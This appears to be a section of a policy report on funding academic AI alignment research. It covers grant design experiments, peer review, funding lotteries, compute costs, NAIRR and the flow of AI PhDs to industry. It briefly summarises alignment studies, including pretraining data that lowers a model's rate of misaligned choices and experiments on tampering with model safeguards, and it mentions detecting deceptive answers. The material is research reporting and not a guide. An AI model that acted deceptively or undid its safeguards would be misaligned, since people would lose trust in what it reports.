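Only three of these ten effects are clearly different from zero after Myers and Tham correct for testing them all at once. Longer grants and larger grants both make professors less concerned with speed, and larger grants make them more likely to expand their existing work. Myers and Tham also report that smaller grants favour new directions, but that result is less certain. They suggest that a new project needs particular people, such as a new postdoctoral researcher, who may be too scarce for professors to spend a large grant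 on it well. If that is right, a funder that wants professors to try alignment research loses little by starting with small grants.

Grant length had almost no effect on risk-taking on average, but tenured and untenured professors responded differently. The effect of doubling the length on the chance of choosing riskier projects was about seven percentage points higher for tenured professors than for untenured ones. Since the average effect was near zero, this implies that the chance rose by roughly four points for tenured professors and fell by about three for untenured ones. This fits Manso's model, because a long grant does little to protect an assistant professor from early failure when her tenure decision is three years away.

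All of these effects are small. Funders who adjust their grants typically change the size or length by 15–30%, which on Myers and Tham's estimates moves the chance of choosing a strategy by one or two percentage points. For example, in 2015 the NIH introduced an award called MIRA that was about 30% longer and 15% smaller than its standard grant. Getting a MIRA instead of the standard grant would change professors' choices by about one percentage point.

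These are answers to hypothetical questions, with nothing at stake. Myers and Tham found that the salaries professors reported mostly matched public records, and that those who answered had similar grants and publications to those who didn't. But few of the people they emailed took part, and each professor decided what counted as "riskier". Everyone also had to pick exactly two changes, so the answers show only priorities and don't distinguish a professor who would do more of everything with a longer grant from one who would change nothing.

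Every hypothetical grant in the experiment also let professors choose their topic, so the results can't show how they would respond to a grant restricted to alignment, or what they would do differently if a funder lifted such a restriction.

### The price of an extra year

Myers and Tham also asked how much grant money professors would give up for more time. Each professor was asked to imagine a donor offering two grants, a shorter one of a stated amount and a longer one, and to name the amount that would make the longer grant equally attractive. The shorter grant averaged $782,000 over three and a half years. Professors would on average have accepted about $607,000 over eight years instead, giving up about $175,000 for four and a half more years, or about $39,000 for each extra year.

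To compare grants of different sizes, Myers and Tham assume that a professor values a grant according to

value = A^g × D^(1−g)

where A is the amount, D is the duration in years, and g, between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on money. If g were 1, she wouldn't care about duration at all. Their estimate is 0.77, or roughly 0.8, which makes a 1% increase in money worth nearly four times as much to her as a 1% increase in time.

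The price of time follows from asking which small changes in A and D leave the value the same. Taking logarithms, the two effects must cancel out:

g × (change in A)/A + (1 − g) × (change in D)/D = 0

Rearranging gives the money she would give up for each year added:

price of an extra year = ((1 − g)/g) × (A/D)

A/D is the grant's annual budget, and with g at 0.8 the fraction in front is a quarter. A professor with the median grant of $300,000 over three years has $100,000 a year, so she would pay $25,000 for an extra year. With $1 million over five years, she would pay $50,000. (The formula gives the price at the starting length. Each added year is worth a little less than the one before, so the price of a whole extra year is nearer $21,000 in the first case and $45,000 in the second.)

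These prices are low for people who say they need time. One likely reason is that professors don't expect to fund a long project from a single grant. A professor can run a ten-year programme on four successive grants, so she wants more money from each rather than more time. This works only if funders keep supporting her subject, which is much more likely in cancer biology than in alignment.

Myers and Tham's theory predicts that professors who can easily raise money elsewhere will care less about grant length, and they report that their data support this. This suggests that grant length would matter more to professors in alignment, which has fewer funders. But the evidence is shaky, because Tham and Myers (2023) reported the opposite from a smaller sample in their July slides. In both the July and December results, professors whose work needs a lot of capital care more about money. Long,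 small grants should therefore appeal more to alignment theorists, and short, large ones to groups that need a lot of compute.

The more applicants' preferences differ, the more strongly a funder can sort them in this way. Myers and Tham divided professors into five groups using characteristics that should predict a preference for money over time. The value of g ranged from 0.73 in the group with the weakest preference for money to 0.81 in the group with the strongest. By the formula, a grant 30% longer and 15% smaller than the standard one is worth about 4% less to the first group and about 8% less to the second. So neither group would choose it on average, and it would mainly attract people with unusual preferences or few alternatives. Reactions to MIRA were similarly mixed. Some researchers were happy to have less money with more stability, while others expected to have to lay people off.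 MIRA also offered more flexibility and less paperwork, which are not in the formula.

### How reviewers score new ideas

Grant terms only matter to researchers whose proposals pass review. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues studied reviewers by running a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers from inside and outside the competition's field and gave each one 15 of the 150 proposals, chosen at random. Reviewers didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was reading it.

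Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Scores differed by 1.1 points on a ten-point scale between the closest and most distant proposals. Because reviewers were assigned at random, the quality of the proposals can't explain the difference. The researchers think that experts notice more faults. They also estimate that using only the closest experts' scores would have moved proposals by an average of more than 30 places in the ranking.

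Reviewers gave higher scores to slightly novel proposals but marked down the most novel ones by about as much as they marked down proposals close to their own field. This finding is weaker, because nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal, and Boudreau and colleagues can't rule out that very novel ideas are worse on average.

Reviewers on grant panels can also change one another's opinions when they discuss proposals. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned reviewers in two real competitions to see scores higher or lower than their own. Reviewers lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. A panel that talks before it votes may therefore be more cautious than its members were when they read the proposals alone. Funders can easily reduce this effect by collecting final scores before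 the discussion, but they would lose whatever reviewers learn from one another.

### What to do when reviewers disagree

Agencies such as the NIH mostly rank proposals by their average score, so a proposal that every reviewer finds fairly good can rank the same as one that half the panel loves and half dislikes. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) tested whether scientists would choose differently. They asked 313 biomedical researchers who had received NIH grants to rank projects for funding, based on real abstracts and made-up review scores.

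The researchers cared most about a project's average score, but they also preferred projects that reviewers disagreed about. They would accept an average 0.1 points lower if the variance of the scores (a measure of how spread out they are) was one unit higher. For example, two projects both averaged 6.3 out of 9, with variances of 3.3 and 9.5. The NIH's method would rank both near the middle. Ranking them by the researchers' preferences would raise the project with the higher variance to the 63rd percentile and lower the other to the 44th.

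Researchers whose own work was closest to a project most strongly favored proposals that reviewers disagreed about, while those furthest away gave disagreement almost no weight. This is consistent with the finding that reviewers are harsher on their own field, because an expert may see more faults in a proposal and still understand why a colleague is excited about it.

In a separate experiment, Carson and colleagues asked 250 other researchers to choose four projects, then told them they could afford only three. They tended to drop one that reviewers had disagreed about. When the budget grew instead, they didn't add more disputed projects. If real panels behave the same way, a temporary fall in success rates, like the recent one at the NSF, particularly harms disputed ideas.

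Ranking projects by the researchers' preferences would change about 5% of funding decisions, or 10% using the preferences of researchers closer to the subject. This change is modest, and nobody has shown that it would be an improvement. The scores were fictional, the choices had no consequences, and Carson and colleagues had no data on whether projects that reviewers disagree about turn out better.

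### A panel with few alignment specialists

All of these reviewer experiments took place in medicine and none involved alignment proposals, but they suggest how a general computer science panel might treat one.

A panel of computer vision researchers who know little about alignment may score an alignment proposal generously because they miss problems that a specialist would see. They would also be worse at telling a good alignment proposal from a weak one. If the panel includes one specialist, she is likely to give the lowest score. With only two reviews, the NSF's current minimum, replacing a reviewer whose expertise is far from the proposal's topic with one whose expertise is close to it could lower the average by about half a point. If the other panel members then see the specialist's score, they may lower theirs too.

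Proposals that look like a small step beyond familiar work would be the most likely to succeed. A new benchmark for deceptive answers has a recognisable form, and a machine-learning reviewer can judge the experiments. A proposal to redefine what counts as deception in a system with no clear beliefs might divide the panel, and outsiders would probably treat the disagreement as a bad sign. A funder could conclude from the results that it was supporting plenty of alignment research while the panel was rejecting the most original proposals.

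Adding alignment specialists to a general panel would help it judge alignment proposals but could lower their scores, because they would face harsher reviewers than the computer vision proposals if those are reviewed by people from further outside their field. The funder could avoid this by comparing alignment proposals only with one another. A targeted call does this automatically, as well as setting aside money. However, a small field has few specialists, many of whom will have strong views about which approach is right, and a panel drawn from one camp could be as narrow as a panel of outsiders.

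### Funding lotteries

If reviewers can't reliably rank proposals, a funder could have them remove the bad ones and then choose among the rest by lottery. *Sceptics and champions*, by Davies and Ingram, quotes a review for UKRI which concluded that panels reliably identify the best and worst applications, but that their decisions become arbitrary in the "upper-midfield". Many proposals near a funding line are presumably in that range.

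The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, tested a lottery in a programme for risky ideas in science and engineering. The foundation says that from 2017 its staff cut each round's applications to a shortlist of 80 to 120. A jury then rejected the unsuitable ones and chose the best 15 to 20. All the fundable proposals, including those the jury had chosen, also went into a draw, so the foundation could compare the jury's choices with projects picked by chance.

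*Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), from DORA, a body that campaigns to reform research assessment, reports that the two groups produced very similar publications, patents and later careers. The lottery also funded more early-career researchers, more women and more projects in small subject areas. The increase in small subjects is encouraging for alignment, which would be one in most general competitions. However, this is the foundation's own assessment, and the whole programme made only 183 grants, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. The jury had also already rejected the weak proposals, so the result supports drawing lots among good proposals but not doing without reviewers.

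A lottery can also show what winning a grant does, because the winners and losers differ only by chance. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began drawing lots among shortlisted applicants in 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 of them for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 5% fewer papers than losers and received 6% more citations. With so few people, though, the data are compatible with anything from a third fewer papers to 39% more. The 7% increase that Jacob and Lefgren found for NIH grants is well within that range, so the trial neither supports nor contradicts it.

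Lotteries can also change who applies. The British Academy introduced one for its small grants in the humanities and social sciences in 2022. Applications have since risen from about 600 to more than 1,100 a round, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). The shares of Black and Asian applicants have risen too. About 60% of applications pass the quality check. The rise in applications fits Adda and Ottaviani's model, and unless the budget grows as fast, each applicant's chance of winning falls. The academy has extended the trial to 2028 because it can't yet judge the research the grants paid for.

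A more drastic option is to hold the lottery before anyone writes a full proposal. A German foundation that funds new ideas in university teaching did this in 2024. It received 6,033 outlines of up to 1,500 characters, drew 500 at random, and sent the resulting full proposals to reviewers, who chose 152. In *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) estimate that applying, reviewing and administration cost €4.2 million, compared with €13.1 million if everyone who wanted to apply had written a full proposal. Most of the saving comes from people not having to write full proposals, which typically took an applicant and their collaborators 72 hours. The estimate relies on applicants' own guesses about whether they would have written one.

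This would be risky in a field with few strong proposals. If 40 of 800 alignment applications were excellent, a draw that kept one in four before review would on average discard 30 of them. Drawing lots after a check by specialists would keep those 40 eligible, and the panel could still directly fund the few that everyone thought outstanding. Carnehl and colleagues emphasise a different remedy for uncertainty, awarding grants in stages. A funder could give many applicants a small first grant and decide on the larger one after seeing some work. That would suit alignment if its reviewers can judge a first result better than a plan, but a short first stage also brings back the pressure for early success, which is a problem in Manso's model.

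### Whether grants change people or select them

The survey's effects of one or two points look hard to reconcile with the HHMI study, in which investigators published 96% more papers in the most cited 1%. Such a small shift towards risky projects wouldn't explain that increase, even if risky projects were much more likely to produce top papers. Suppose half of a laboratory's projects are risky, and 10% of risky projects lead to a top paper but only 2% of safe ones do. The laboratory gets six top papers from every 100 projects. Making two more of those projects risky raises this to 6.16, an increase of less than 3%. Even making every project risky would raise it only to ten, an increase of 67%.

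The two findings can both be right because they measure different things. Myers and Tham changed only the length and size of a single grant, for randomly chosen professors who kept the same jobs, colleagues and promotion rules. An HHMI appointment changes many more terms, and HHMI chooses its investigators, so part of the 96% may be due to selection.

Myers and Tham conclude that grant design probably affects who seeks a grant more than how the winners work. Their evidence that it changes winners' work only slightly is fairly direct for a survey. Their conclusion about who applies is more of an inference, because they measured preferences and not applications, though the British Academy's experience shows that changing the rules can bring in many new applicants.

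Selection makes a grant programme look more effective than it is, which is a problem for evaluators, but it can be useful to a funder building a field. A professor who already wants to work on alignment but can't pay a student will do more of it with a grant, even if her interests don't change. Another who already has money for the same project may add very little, yet both would appear in the funder's records as successful alignment researchers. Applying can also change people who don't win, since someone who has spent a month planning an alignment project has already done some of the work of switching.

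AISI could have separated these effects by drawing the Alignment Project's 60 winners at random from the 101 shortlisted proposals. The New Zealand trial shows that a trial this small can't detect a modest change in the number of papers, but it could detect a large change in what researchers work on. If 80% of the winners and 40% of the losers were still working on alignment three years later, the difference would be far too large to be luck, but luck could explain a difference between 70% and 60%.

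## Measurements of academic computing power and the public programmes that supply it

A professor who wins a grant for alignment research may still lack the chips to run her experiments. Whether she has enough depends on the experiments, because some alignment projects need hundreds of times as much compute as others.

### What university researchers have

The figure of about four GPUs per researcher that Allen and Taufer cite comes from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions about the computing resources they could use for a single project. Respondents could typically use four GPUs for days at a time. Some could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, then Nvidia's newest data-centre chips, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

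This baseline is small and dated. The survey took place in April 2024 and recruited respondents through social media and personal contacts. About 60% of them were PhD students, who may not know what computing resources their professors could get. People who are short of chips also have more reason to answer.

Khandelwal and colleagues also compared buying GPUs with renting them. A machine with eight A100s, the generation before the H100, cost less than $200,000 to own, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000, or $1.86 per GPU-hour. Even if a laboratory could pay that rate only for the hours it needed, buying would be cheaper if it used the machine more than 31% of the time.

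The NSF's limits on buying general-purpose computers could therefore push professors towards the more expensive option, but many seem to get around these limits. Individual professors' grants typically pay for laboratory GPU clusters, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024), the report of an NSF-supported workshop. Graduate students then have to maintain the clusters, replacing failed parts and updating software, which researchers in companies don't have to do.

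One of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents said that waits for GPUs on university clusters could last two or three days, and another said that they were much longer around deadlines. In addition, 41% of respondents had no way to run one job across several machines, which rules out work on the largest models.

### Compute and citations

Published papers use about as much hardware as those respondents had. Hao and colleagues collected papers including 5,889 accepted ones on foundation models, and found a median of four GPUs per paper. The mean was 46, because a few papers used very large clusters. Only studies of pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, used significantly more GPUs than the rest. These figures come from the roughly one paper in six that gave a GPU count, and the counts were often too low. In a separate check of 140 papers, 46% of first authors said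 they had used more GPUs than the paper reported, and 15% said fewer.

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, studied 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. They measured hardware by its peak speed, the number of GPUs multiplied by the operations each can perform per second. Among papers that gave enough detail, the median rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, the rated speed of four A100s. A typical project in 2025 could still be described as using about four GPUs, though the chips had become much faster.

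Papers with more hardware were cited only slightly more. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the best-equipped 20% of papers had 84–90% of the total computing capability but received 27–32% of the citations, compared with the roughly 20% expected if hardware made no difference. After adjusting for topic, year and venue, Chen and colleagues found that papers with ten times the hardware ranked 3.5 percentile points higher in citations. Hao and colleagues report a clearer link between computing speed and citations, but acknowledge that reputation and other resources probably explain part of it.

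A professor who cares about citations therefore has little reason to seek more GPUs. Compute may still have a substantial effect on what universities study, because these papers all describe finished projects, and a professor with four GPUs is unlikely to start one that needs 400. Gil and Jha report that academics plan their research around the machines they can get without too much trouble. The workshop's participants were AI researchers and research computing specialists, who stand to gain from more public spending on computing. But most of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents also said they would run more expensive experiments if they had the hardware.

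### What four alignment projects would cost

Suppose a professor has a typical American grant of $300,000 over three years, or $100,000 a year. She rents H100s at $1.75 an hour, the rate *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses to cost its experiments. The table estimates what she would spend on four kinds of project. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Project | Compute | Cost | Share of one year's grant |
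|---|---|---|---|
| Putting 33,000 questions to each of five models through a paid interface | 83 million tokens in, 83–835 million out | $1,700–$13,000 | 2–13% |
| Interpretability on an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters | 5,760 H100-hours | $10,000 | 10% |
| Retraining a model of that size 20 times | 24,000 H100-hours | $42,000 | 42% |
| Training four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch | 80,000 H100-hours | $140,000 | 140% |

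**Testing through a paid interface.** The number of questions comes from Tice and colleagues' test, which has 4,174 scenarios in eight formats. The estimate assumes 500 tokens per question and prices of $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the rates in a sample application in Michael and Middelkoop's *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (2025). The lower cost assumes 500-token answers and the higher one 5,000-token answers, which a model that reasons at length could easily produce. *OpenMHC* (2026), a study of data from wearable health devices, reports a list price within this range, about $3,400, for its tests on Google's Gemini, though a free research allocation covered it.

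Testing agents costs much more, because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. If an agent reads two million tokens and writes 50,000 for each of 500 tasks, one pass through the tasks costs about $5,400. Five passes with each of five models would cost $134,000, before any discount for repeated text.

**Interpretability.** A model usually needs two bytes of memory per parameter to run, so one with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes and barely fits on two 80-gigabyte chips. That leaves little room to record what happens inside it. The estimate allows eight chips for 30 days. Most of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents could not use that many at once, but a professor could rent them for that period for a tenth of a year's grant.

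**Retraining.** Recent safety papers that retrain small models have used very few chips. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a method for making reasoning models safer, used two H100s, and *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) used two or three at a time. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) used a seven-billion-parameter model to score answers and needed at most 240 A100-hours for a full round of training. An H100 is roughly twice as fast as an A100, so the same round would cost about $210. The table assumes that a model ten times larger needs ten times the compute, and allows 20 rounds for comparing methods and recovering from mistakes.

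Memory may be a bigger obstacle than cost. The standard way of updating every parameter takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips must hold the gradients and the optimiser's running averages as well as the parameters themselves. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1,120 gigabytes, or at least fourteen 80-gigabyte chips. Machines commonly hold eight chips, so the professor needs two machines that can work as one. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 200 chips. She could instead train a small set of added parameters, which takes far less memory but may not change the model as deeply.

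**Training from scratch.** The compute for pre-training depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of text:

GPU-hours = 6 × N × D / (3,600 × F × u)

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, F the chip's peak speed in operations per second, and u the share of that speed it achieves in practice. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. An H100's peak speed is about 990 trillion operations per second, so each run would take one H100 about 6,400 hours at full speed. They report about 20,000 hours, which implies that u was about 0.32.

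By the same formula and at the same efficiency, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens would take about 516,000 GPU-hours and cost $900,000. Experiments that use less text cost proportionally less. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), a study of how models memorise their training data, needed about 3,060 GPU-hours for a model with eight billion parameters. Its reported speed implies about 83 billion tokens, and the run would cost $5,400 at $1.75 an hour. *No Safe Dose* (2026), which tested how unsafe training pictures affect image generators, used about 3,400 GPU-hours, or roughly $6,000, for 21 training runs and their evaluation.

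Good engineering can save as much computing time as a grant provides. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four A100s could train Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, in 18 days, or about 1,730 GPU-hours. Its developers had used 64 GPUs for three days, or about 4,600 GPU-hours. The 18-day figure is extrapolated from a few training steps, so it leaves out breakdowns and restarts. Not every group gets these savings: *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports 5,700 A100-hours for a model of the same size. Even with every optimisation, a Pythia model the size of Tice and colleagues' model would take four A100s 170 days.

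In one such experiment, Tice and colleagues changed only what the training text said about AI. The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time on their main test. Adding invented documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the text, reduced this to 9%. Most of the benefit remained when they added the documents only in the last tenth of training, so another group could start from a partly trained public model and run a follow-up in about 2,000 hours, or for $3,500. One expensive project can make many others affordable if its owners release the models, as Tice and colleagues did.

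The professor's real costs will probably be higher than those in the table. *OpenMHC* used up to 1,400 GPU-hours for its reported experiments and another 2,200 for preliminary ones, so the full project took about two and a half times as many GPU-hours as the reported experiments alone. The price of $1.75 an hour is also low, since Amazon's five-year rate for the older A100 was $1.86. At $3.50 an hour, the retraining project would cost $84,000.

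She also has to pay for a student and the university's overheads. If these take $80,000 a year, she has $20,000 left, enough for either the interpretability project or a modest set of interface tests. If she saved that $20,000 for three years, she could pay for the retraining project once, at the lower price. A shortage of compute is therefore a good explanation for why universities do little work that trains large models, but it would not easily explain any shortage of interpretability research or small-scale testing.

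### Access to companies' models

More computing power doesn't help a researcher who needs a model that its owner won't share. Gil and Jha note that paid interfaces give researchers a model's answers but not the model itself, which limits what they can study. A professor can use an interface to check whether a model gives deceptive answers, but she needs the parameters or an arrangement with the company to find out whether the model's internal activity reveals the deception. If the company is still testing the model privately, she can't do either experiment without the company's permission.

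Public money can solve part of this problem. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University will let American researchers study the internal computations of large models on a shared supercomputer. A professor using it wouldn't need eight chips of her own. But the service can offer only models whose parameters it can obtain, which excludes those that companies keep private.

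Some professors get access to industry computing power by working for a company one day a week or during extended leave. Gil and Jha report that these professors can use large clusters and proprietary models, but often can't publish what they do there. The arrangement helps the professor's own understanding more than it helps the field, and the company decides whom to invite.

How much the lack of access matters depends on whether results from open-weight models carry over to the most capable ones. If a deception detector works the same way on both, universities can develop it on open models and leave the final check to companies. But researchers without access could spend years on the wrong version of the problem if deception takes a different form in more capable models. A company could test this by repeating published open-model experiments on its unreleased systems and reporting how many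 results held up.

### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main American programme for supplying compute to AI researchers. The NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024, with computing power from federal agencies and companies. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch 2026) reports that NAIRR had reached about 900 research teams and educators after two and a half years.

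The NAIRR Pilot's larger allocations are big enough for serious alignment work. NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, reports that one of its researchers received 50,000 GPU-hours for a project on vision models. On A100s, that would be worth about $44,000 at the prices above, enough for four of the interpretability projects in the table. A much larger allocation went to *Hubble* (2025), a set of models for studying memorisation, which used 200,000 A100-hours, or about 130 days of continuous running on 64 GPUs. The Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* page sets no upper limit on requests.

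Total supply is harder to judge. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists five federally supported systems with 1,360 H100-class chips between them, as well as many older chips. Running continuously, the 1,360 chips would provide 11.9 million GPU-hours a year, or 33,000 hours per project if 360 new projects a year shared them equally. The real figure must be lower, since researchers also use some of these machines through ACCESS, the NSF's general computing programme. Sourwine, a writer for the Center for Digital Education, reports that a shortage of GPUs limits both experienced and new NAIRR users.

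Companies add to this supply, but they can also withdraw their contributions. In *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*, Voltage Park promises one million H100-hours, enough for 50 training runs like those of Tice and colleagues. Dahan and colleagues list the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Nvidia as "on pause". The 200,000 hours used for *Hubble* came through Nvidia's service, so a similar project would now have to get its compute elsewhere.

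OpenAI and Anthropic provide access to their models through NAIRR, which lowers the cost of interface tests. This also makes the companies both suppliers and subjects of some safety research. Every provider has a representative on a committee that matches successful proposals to resources. Applicants can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the companies only if they request only government-funded resources. A professor who wants to test a company's model for deception through NAIRR would therefore have to accept that the company may see her plan in advance.

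### Waiting and renewal

A full NAIRR request takes three pages, far fewer than an NSF grant proposal. At least two reviewers read it, and Dahan and colleagues tell applicants to expect a decision within three months and another one to three weeks to get started. The timetable was shorter at first. In 2024 the University of Rhode Island told its staff in *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* that requests sent by the 15th would be answered by the end of that month. These are stated timetables, so actual waits may differ.

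A researcher could wait three months and three weeks, or about 110 days, for chips. That is almost as long as the median foundation-model project, which Hao and colleagues found lasted 123 days. Smaller "start-up" requests get an answer within two weeks, but they cover only one system for at most three months.

The rules also suit settled plans better than exploration. Reviewers look for readiness and near-term progress, and want to see how the applicant calculated the GPU-hours requested. In one request that Michael and Middelkoop present as excellent, the applicants multiply 200 training runs by the GPU-hours measured in a similar earlier run, and divide the total between two machines. Gil and Jha point out that the AI research needing the most compute is often highly exploratory, so researchers can't easily predict how much they will need. A student who wants to follow up an odd result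 the week before a conference deadline will use whatever computers her own laboratory has.

NAIRR provides compute but no research funding, and it expects applicants to have funding already. An academic without funding could wait 6.5 months for the NSF to decide on a grant, then nearly four more months for compute. She then has to use the allocation within 12 months, though her student's doctorate may last five years. A funder can spare her the second competition by including compute credits in its grants.

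### Who gets the time

Allen and Taufer report that, from 2014 to 2023, US universities in the top category for research activity accounted for about 71% of users of the NSF's shared national systems and roughly three-quarters of the computing time. This isn't necessarily unfair, because those universities also do most of the research, but the time doesn't go mainly to people whose own institutions have no chips. Gil and Jha found that many AI researchers don't know the national systems exist, and that others don't feel comfortable competing for time on them.

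NAIRR's announcements give the number of teams and students but not the share of computing time that goes to safety. Its stated priorities have moved away from safety, at least in name. The NAIRR Pilot's first call, in 2024, put safe, secure and trustworthy AI first and mentioned interpretability and alignment with values. By May 2024, AI safety was one of five areas of application, alongside subjects such as cancer and farming. The six priorities that Dahan and colleagues showed in January 2026 don't include the word "safety". The first combines AI methods for scientific discovery with "interpretability, security and trust", so an interpretability project still fits well, but a project on the theory of how models acquire goals would be harder to justify.

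Some safety projects receive computing time. The first 35 awards included work on the safety and security of language models, as well as on mapping permafrost and identifying farm pests, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). Two of the five projects that the NSF highlighted after two years concern security or interpretability, but because the NSF hand-picked those five, they are weak evidence about the several hundred others.

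NAIRR publishes the title, abstract and allocated resources of each project, so a small team could read the roughly 900 entries fairly quickly and work out what share of the hours went to alignment and to safety more broadly. If alignment received very little, the team would need the rejected proposals to tell whether reviewers disliked the subject or hardly anyone had applied.

### New American money

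The pilot was due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026), and the NSF is now making it permanent. In September 2026 the agency awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. Bruch's list of its tasks includes coordinating providers, running a single website for applications, and training and supporting users. The centre could shorten the wait and make public systems easier to use, both of which Gil and Jha's workshop asked for. But the list doesn't include buying chips, so the centre won't by itself relieve the shortage of GPUs.

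In August 2026 the NSF announced a second programme, which will provide $100 million for state and regional AI infrastructure hubs, starting with ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). If the hubs spent half of that on H100s at about $32,500 each, the price Khandelwal and colleagues' figures imply for 2024, they could buy roughly 1,540. That would more than double the number of H100-class chips on Dahan and colleagues' list. But the hubs also have to train a workforce, and the programme's stated aim is to speed up scientific discovery with AI, so alignment researchers will be competing with chemists and biologists for the same machines.

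The NSF award that supports ACCESS ends in 2027, according to Allen and Taufer. The programme's future after that is uncertain, so a professor planning a five-year project can't yet know which programme she will apply to in the third year.

### Britain and Europe

Some European countries have put far more chips into single public systems. One of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents mentioned a Swiss plan to give the country's universities 10,000 H100-class GPUs, more than seven times the number on NAIRR's list. Britain's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448, and JUPITER, in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000. The comparison somewhat overstates Europe's lead, because the American list leaves out the Department of Energy's largest machines, for which researchers apply separately. All these systems also serve other sciences, so the number of chips doesn't show how many an alignment researcher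 can use.

British public compute has supported safety research. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and AISI, tested whether removing dangerous material from a model's training text makes the model's safeguards harder to undo. The team ran its tampering experiments on the Isambard cluster and developed its text filters on GPUs that a cloud company donated to EleutherAI. NAIRR also accepts applications from American non-profits. A larger public supply of chips could therefore increase alignment research without universities doing any more of it.

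## Surveys and career data on explanations other than grants

If universities neglect alignment research that needs little compute, it may be because companies are hiring the people who would have done it, because academic careers reward other work, or because academics don't think the subject is worth their time yet. A shortage of compute can't easily explain that neglect.

### Where new AI PhDs go

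The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023. Eastwood, who summarised their article for MIT, adds that companies' lead in computing power and data helps them hire.

The rise in industry's share of new AI PhDs seems to have stopped. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows about 63% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada going to industry in 2024 and 32% to academia, with industry's share flat since 2022. The number of graduates grew 22% over that period, so if the share was flat, industry must have hired about 22% more of them, which contradicts the report's claim that all the growth went to academia. Other figures for industry's share are higher, such as the 70% for 2023 in Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with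 huge pay packages* (2025), probably because sources differ on who counts as an AI PhD.

*Doctoral Programs*, part of the Computing Research Association's annual survey, covers all of computing. Industry's share of new American PhDs fell from 63% in 2022 to 55% in 2024, then rose to 61% in 2025. In 2025, 488 graduates took academic jobs, and departments didn't know what had happened to more than a quarter of that year's new PhDs. If one in ten of those 488 worked on alignment, universities would gain nearly 50 alignment researchers a year, so industry hiring still leaves universities plenty of people to recruit.

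Industry may take the best researchers, though. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) tested whether publishing success leads researchers to leave for industry. They followed about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020 to ICLR, a leading AI conference that makes its rejected papers and reviewers' scores public. They compared accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar scores and backgrounds. An acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six big technology companies by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two years.

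The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers. Among students, an acceptance moved men towards the big companies and women towards tenure-track jobs. A grant that helps students publish good alignment papers could therefore speed up men's departure from universities. It could perhaps speed up women's too, since the six companies don't include OpenAI or Anthropic and the result doesn't cover moves to them.

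Five years after moving, researchers at the big companies were publishing 46% fewer AI papers than those who had taken tenure-track jobs. Some of the company researchers were surely doing work that their employers kept private.

### Professors who leave

Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won his field's most prestigious award in July 2026 and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division, as Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*. The same month, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois, who have both studied how trustworthy language models are, joined Meta, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026) cites a rough count by The Atlantic of at least 80 current or former professors at four leading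 AI companies.

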